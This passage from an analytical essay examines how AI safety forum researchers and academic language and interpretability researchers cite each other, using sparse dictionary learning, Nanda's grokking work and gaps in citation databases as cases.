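| Changes how they think about what models can do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Only nine survey respondents said that interpretability did not affect their work. Most thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but still possible. People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than outsiders did, perhaps because outsiders mainly see its best papers. The survey probably overstates interpretability's influence, because the team recruited through its own networks, social media and mailing lists, and people who care about the subject were more likely to answer.

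The study by Mosbach's team is good evidence that language researchers read interpretability research, but we can learn little from it about whether they read the safety community's part of it. Saphra and Wiegreffe reported in 2024 that mechanistic researchers had begun submitting to general machine-learning conferences but not to the specialised language venues. Most of the 477 interpretability papers that Mosbach's team started from are therefore probably by language researchers. Twenty-one respondents listed safety among their research areas, but the team did not report their answers separately. The study did find some traces of the safety community's influence. Respondents named a few blog and forum posts that had influenced them, and the team listed "residual stream" among its examples of influential new metaphors. The term comes from a 2021 Anthropic article and means the running total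 that each layer of a model reads from and adds to.

### The case of sparse dictionary learning

Sparse dictionary learning is a good test of whether the two communities cite each other, because academics developed the method long before safety researchers made it popular. Safety researchers adopted it because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature corresponds to a combination of neurons.

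Cunningham and colleagues tried to recover these combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input. For an activation vector x, it computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

where M and b are learned, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each row of M is a feature in the "dictionary", and c records how strongly each feature is present. Training minimises

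‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the entries of c)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second encourages the network to use few features at a time. α sets the balance between them. To test whether the features made sense, Cunningham's team had a language model describe each one and then use the description to predict where the feature would be active. The features, one of which responded only to apostrophes, scored higher than individual neurons and directions found by standard statistical methods, though the advantage was minimal in the final layer.

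The method dates from the 1990s, when the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to model how cells in the visual system respond to images. Machine-learning researchers later built networks on the same principle. For example, *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, used them to prepare image classifiers for training. Language researchers had also long been interested in sparsity. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven papers on it from 2018 to 2023, including a 2018 paper that used it to make word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) easier to interpret. In 2021, another team applied dictionary learning to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

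Safety-side papers cite much of this history. Cunningham and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field, and describe the 2021 transformer paper as similar to their own. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites Olshausen and Field, Makhzani and Frey, and an Alignment Forum post. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the arXiv version of an article Anthropic published on its website in 2024, credits the 2021 paper and several earlier applications to embeddings. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which had safety funding, traces the method back to the 1990s.

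Critics say that the safety community did worse at crediting people who had already studied the same questions. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote the language researcher Shauli Ravfogel, who said in 2023 that a post using an autoencoder ignored much of the earlier work and that many of its claims had already been published. The two articles that Casper criticised in *EIS V* were about superposition, which overlaps with what academics call disentanglement, the attempt to make each part of a model's internal representation stand for one thing. A reader of his post thought that safety researchers had also not engaged with closely related work by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts when they devised causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a model's behaviour. The reader admitted to not having looked closely.

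Academic papers have cited safety research in return. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) cites the 2018 word-embedding paper and Cunningham's paper together as sources for the same method. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) cites both earlier research on sparse word vectors and Anthropic's 2023 article on dictionary learning. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) draws on both mathematical work about when dictionary learning succeeds and Anthropic's articles. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a post on the forum LessWrong, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites one on the Alignment Forum.

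Sparse autoencoders have also spread to work with no obvious link to safety. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cites papers that use them to retrieve documents and select training data.

These examples show that citations run in both directions, but not how often. Almost any paper about sparse autoencoders will cite the 2023 papers that made them popular. A better test would measure what share of the papers citing Cunningham's also cite at least one of the seven earlier papers by language researchers. A low share would mean that newcomers had learned the method from the safety community without finding the language research behind it.

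### Have the two communities merged?

Most commentary from 2025 and 2026 describes the communities as moving closer together. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that scattered groups "increasingly converged" under the term "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra, a co-author, had noted with Wiegreffe in 2024 that popular guides to the field often began their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. The 2026 survey goes back to 1969 and compares the search for circuits in today's language models with 1990s work that extracted simple formal machines from earlier neural networks.

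Researchers from the two communities also write papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research, as well as academics from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University. They include Geiger, one of the researchers whose work the reader of *EIS V* thought neglected. Belinkov, who complained in 2023 about missing citations, wrote the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) with Samuel Marks of Anthropic and others. *Computational Linguistics* accepted it in September 2025.

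Contact has increased at meetings too. Potts (2025) wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a gathering of academic and industry researchers organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Mechanistic researchers now also present work at natural language processing conferences. ACL's restrictions on preprints had discouraged them from submitting, but ACL changed its policy in 2024. Its 2026 conference included *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues), which calls for common standards for checking the field's experiments.

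Other papers describe a less complete merger. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the quarrel led both sides to re-examine and combine their methods, but academics have not widely adopted the word "mechanistic". This is hard to reconcile with Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of language researchers embracing the label, and neither paper counts its use. *Unboxing the Black Box* also says both communities share the goal of AI safety, but many language researchers were asking about grammar. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still associates mechanistic interpretability closely with Anthropic, AI safety and effective altruism, while noting that academic labs increasingly work on it. It also reports a newer split between an "ambitious" camp that wants a full scientific theory of how models work and a "pragmatic" camp that wants to fix particular problems.

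Joint surveys are weaker evidence of a merger than they may seem, because a survey aims to cover a whole subject and will cite both communities even if ordinary papers do not. Joint authorship also makes citations between the communities harder to count, since a paper by Belinkov and an Anthropic researcher belongs to both. A count would need to classify papers by their lead authors' backgrounds, as Saphra and Wiegreffe did, and put jointly led papers in a separate class. It would also have to include laboratory articles published only on the web, and compare papers from before and after mid-2023, when mechanistic interpretability researchers started to publish more at conferences.

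## How do forum posts and conference papers cite differently?

A conference paper ends with a formal list of the works it cites. Most papers also have a related-work section, which compares the research with earlier work, and reviewers can ask for missing references before they recommend acceptance. A forum post usually has no reference list and no reviewers. Its author links words in the text to sources such as papers, other posts, code or Twitter messages, and readers raise objections in the comments.

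Citation databases depend on reference lists. Software can match an entry that gives the authors, title and year to a record of the cited work. A link attached to the word "this" in a forum post gives the software only a web address, and a program that saves the post's text without its links loses the address too. Beneath each post, LessWrong lists the later posts and comments that link to it, which works as a citation count but covers only links from the forums.

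### One piece of research in two forms

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) studied grokking, in which a small neural network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, learns a rule that works on new ones. Their main example was a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 plus 20 makes 7. They analysed the trained network and found that it represents the numbers as sine and cosine waves and combines them with trigonometric identities. They published this as a long post on the Alignment Forum, with a notebook of code. They and three co-authors then wrote a revised version, which ICLR accepted in 2023.

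The post names at least nine earlier works. Six are research papers, including the OpenAI paper that first described grokking. Two are articles by Anthropic's interpretability team, and one is a blog post by Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-authored the conference paper. The total is higher because some links have no title beside them. Nanda mentions in a comment, for instance, that he had cited a paper on repeated training data.

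None of the nine cited works is a forum post, and most are ordinary machine-learning research, which doesn't fit the idea that forum authors cite only one another. But Nanda had recently left Anthropic's interpretability team, so he probably knew the research literature better than a typical forum author. A fair test would count the links in a random sample of posts, which nobody seems to have done.

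The comments on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* partly served as peer review. One reader used an invented model with 101 weights to argue that the sudden learning was a side effect of the training algorithm Nanda had used. In January 2023 the same reader withdrew the argument and explained which assumption had failed. Another reader linked to a related blog article. When a third questioned the evidence for part of the explanation, Nanda pointed to a video on Twitter. No database will count the blog link as a citation, because it appears only in a comment. If a conference reviewer had suggested the article, it might have ended up in the reference list, where a database could count it.

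Nanda later reviewed his own post and the paper. He wrote that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments "much better and clearer", though he gave much of the credit to a co-author, Lawrence Chan. He regretted that some of the more interesting speculation had moved to an appendix. He now asks readers to cite the arXiv paper, so a citation study would probably miss the post where the work first appeared.

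### What stays on the forum

In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues compared 707 arXiv papers on alignment with 2,138 Alignment Forum posts. Software sorted the texts into five groups based on the wording of their titles and their abstracts or opening paragraphs, and the team then named the groups.

| Topic | What it covers | Main outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | arXiv |
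| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | Working out what people want and keeping systems from acting against it | Alignment Forum |
| AI governance | How societies can manage the arrival of advanced AI | Alignment Forum |

Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. The boundary was gradual, and a classifier trained only on arXiv papers also identified forum posts as alignment research.

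Posts had fewer authors than papers. Most posts had one author or a team of fewer than five, while a few arXiv papers had more than 60. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the forum did not let all users list co-authors until 2019, and that its emphasis on speed may discourage large collaborations. They also suspect that some arXiv papers list people who contributed little.

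The five most prolific authors in alignment foundations had 444 articles between them, which is 45% of the 988 in that group, or somewhat less if they wrote some together. In tool alignment, the top five had at most 13%. With so few people writing so much of the theory, many citations within it would be to their own earlier posts. A high within-field citation share for alignment theory could therefore partly reflect a few people building on their own work.

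The three-to-one ratio of posts to papers is less certain than the split by topic. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the number of arXiv papers in their dataset dropped sharply after 2019 and suspected that they had missed recent ones. If the 4,621 further papers their classifier identified count as alignment research, arXiv had more than twice as many articles as the forum. They also excluded from the comparison 323 reports available only as PDFs, some of which may have been governance research. Their figures describe the field before safety papers became common at the main conferences.

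Some topics have barely reached those conferences since. Of the 2,328 safety papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in the 2026 conference tracker, 9 were on control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users. Five were on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a fault so they can study it. Two were on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. Together these topics made up 0.7% of the safety papers.

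The classification may undercount control papers. The tracker's compilers gave each paper a single topic, so a paper on catching a misbehaving model could count as monitoring, which had 53 papers, instead of control. Even so, we can't learn much about whom control researchers cite from a citation study limited to these conferences.

### What the databases contain

Traditional databases cover little outside journals and conferences. *AI safety*, a 2020 quantitative survey, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work up to 2019. Conference papers made up 47.7% of what it found and journal articles 39.9%. Reviews, books and book chapters accounted for most of the rest, and only 2.8% fell under "other", where a forum post would most naturally belong. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded preprints as well as posts from their 2025 review, although they acknowledge that safety research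 often appears first on sites such as arXiv.

OpenAlex, the open database to which ETO has added its safety labels, includes most arXiv papers. But Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), who used it in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* to compare research by five AI companies and six American universities, found that it omits papers published on company websites and returned nothing for Anthropic. They had searched by institution, so some of Anthropic's arXiv papers may have been in the database without the company's name attached.

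To fill the gap, Strauss and colleagues collected publications, including research blog posts, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then searched Google Scholar for each title to get citation counts, using approximate matching because titles vary between versions. In the completed data, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities. A study that used only OpenAlex would have left out one of the three most-cited producers of this research.

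Google Scholar covers the most, but it relies on how a website describes its own pages. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a 2023 post, asked for an easier way to cite the forums. In a discussion of the post, Nanda said that a button producing a formatted reference would be easy to add but not very useful unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts. Gwern Branwen replied that he had got his own site into Google Scholar by adding a few hidden labels to each page for its title, author and date. He still has to merge records by hand when Google Scholar splits citations to one work across several records.

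Without those labels, Google Scholar fills in the missing details from the page's code and may display the wrong title, according to *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, which concerns the effective altruism movement's forum. A citation that uses the post's real title might then fail to match the record.

AI laboratories often publish an article as both a web version and an arXiv copy. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for example, could be cited only as a web page until 2026. The database of safety papers built by following citations lacked two articles by Anthropic's interpretability team. A former member of the team explained that the articles' arXiv copies had roughly zero citations. Readers probably cite the web versions, which also contain extra results, so the low counts don't show how many people read the articles.

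Removing duplicates doesn't fully solve the problem. Strauss and colleagues removed duplicate records by title, which works when both versions have the same title. Nanda's forum post and conference paper have different titles, so this method would count them as two separate works.

### Which way the gaps push the figures

These gaps affect the two halves of the isolation claim in opposite ways. Losing references to posts and web articles lowers the share of safety papers' citations that go to other safety work, which makes safety authors look more open than they are. It also lowers the measured rate at which mainstream papers cite safety research, which exaggerates the mainstream's neglect of it.

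| Gap in the data | Within-field share of safety papers | Mainstream propensity to cite safety |
|---|---|---|
| The study drops references to posts and web articles | Too low | Too low |
| The study counts posts and web articles as work from outside the field | Too low | Too low |
| The database counts only citations to the arXiv copy of a web article | Too low | Too low |
| The study ignores links made in posts | Probably too low | No effect |
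| The study counts the web version and the arXiv copy as two safety works | No effect | Slightly too low |

The last row assumes that the study finds the citations to both versions. The extra record increases safety research's apparent share of the corpus, which slightly raises the number of citations expected by chance. It also lowers the average number of citations per work. The fourth row assumes that posts link to safety writing more often than papers cite it, which seems likely but lacks good evidence.

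The first two rows can make a large difference to a paper with ties to the forums. For the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, dropping the eight safety web pages lowers the within-field share from 54% to 41%, and counting them as outside work lowers it to 31%. The share for the paper by Chen and colleagues, which depends less on such pages, falls only from 53% to 45% if they count as outside work.

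Missing web articles could also make mainstream authors seem more isolated from safety research than they are. Suppose their true propensity to cite safety research is 0.13, and 30% of their citations to it go to laboratory articles that the database doesn't contain. The measured propensity would be about 0.09, just below the level of 0.1 that suggests isolation. To avoid this, a study could search the raw text of reference lists for the names of the forums and the laboratories' websites instead of relying on matched records.

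### How often do papers cite posts?

There appears to be no published count of academic citations to LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. The four reference lists sorted by hand all came from safety papers, so they don't show how often mainstream papers cite forum posts.

The closest data come from university blogs. *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere* (Arrebola, 2017) found that scholarly publications were increasingly citing the blogs of the London School of Economics (LSE). The most cited blog was about the impact of research, and researchers in that field may be more willing than most to cite unconventional sources. In Scopus data from April 2017 published by the LSE, more than 80% of the articles and books citing its blogs were in the social sciences. So academics do cite blogs, but mostly those in their own area. If forum posts follow the same pattern, most of their citations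 come from safety authors. The comparison is loose because LSE blogs carry the name of a well-known university and LessWrong does not.

Some researchers also don't know what kind of source a forum post is. *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source* asked for help justifying such a citation in a dissertation. One reply said posts can resemble anything from news reports to unreviewed papers or textbook chapters, depending on the author and on how well established the claims are. That is accurate, but it leaves each citing author to judge a post's quality, which a journal or conference would normally have done for a paper.

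*Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, a short LessWrong post, argues that policy reports largely ignore research on the two forums partly because neither site offers a tool for producing a formatted reference. This may matter a little, but few mainstream authors who wanted to cite a post would give up because they had to type the reference themselves. Not finding the post seems a much bigger obstacle.

### The argument over where to publish

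People who want more forum work on arXiv mostly argue that it would make the work more visible. An arXiv paper appears in Google Scholar searches and can collect citations, which bring more readers. One former research consultant, who used to summarise evidence for companies and governments, said that these summaries almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and the publication databases didn't index. A paper also lets readers judge the content without first forming an opinion about LessWrong.

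The best-documented example is a paper on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. The paper began as a forum post. According to one of its authors, it received 7 citations in its first year and about 50 more in the years that followed. He estimated that he and his collaborators spent about 100 hours turning the post into a paper. Another researcher logged 89 hours on a similar conversion, after writing the original post in fewer than 20. Some of that time went into text, diagrams and references that he considered real improvements.

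Submitting to a conference takes more work than posting on a forum, and it brings peer review. If reviewers make authors read and cite older work, a post turned into a conference paper would cite more outside research, and its citations would be easier to count. Review improved the grokking paper, although Nanda doesn't say whether the reviewers asked for more references.

Nanda was nevertheless unsure whether submitting had been worthwhile. He estimated that less than half of the paper's benefit in attracting people to interpretability came from the conference, and thought Twitter, where the work had 300,000 views, mattered much more. The paper passed 100 citations in under a year, but he called a good part of them "semi-fake", because authors were citing it only to show that mechanistic interpretability exists as a field. The work spread through the forum, Twitter, arXiv and ICLR, so we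 can't tell from its citation count how much each contributed.

Opponents also question whether the field needs more academic papers. In the comments on *Publish or perish*, one participant pointed out that thousands of people already have funding that depends on producing work academics can read, and asked what a dozen more would change. The answer was that those people aren't funded to do the right kind of research. This is a fair reply if forum researchers work on questions that academics neglect, as the tracker's 9 papers on control suggest, because sending some of that work to conferences would then add research that the thousands already funded don't produce.

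Publishing outside the forums is meant to reach people who aren't safety researchers. Others object that a paper adds little for safety researchers themselves, which is true, because a search for a safety topic brings up the forums first and a web page is easier to browse than a PDF. A more serious objection is that some results might speed up the development of dangerous AI, so their authors would rather not advertise them. But that is a reason to keep a result secret, and it has little force once the result is on a public forum.

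Posting to arXiv looks like the better choice for most finished research, since it makes the work citable without months of review. But arXiv's volunteer moderators can reject submissions, and they rejected the grokking post twice, first as a PDF printed from the web page and then in LaTeX, the typesetting format that machine-learning researchers use. Nanda had been paying someone about $200 for the conversion. One experienced researcher advised forum authors not to submit anything that had taken less than 300 hours of work, while a mathematician with 28 papers on the site said he had never had a problem.

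Theoretical and speculative writing seems the hardest to move off forums. ArXiv also rejected a PDF of a forum series on the safety of brain-like AI. It gave no reason, but the author suspected the layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the cross-disciplinary content with little mathematics. He posted it on OSF, another public repository, instead.
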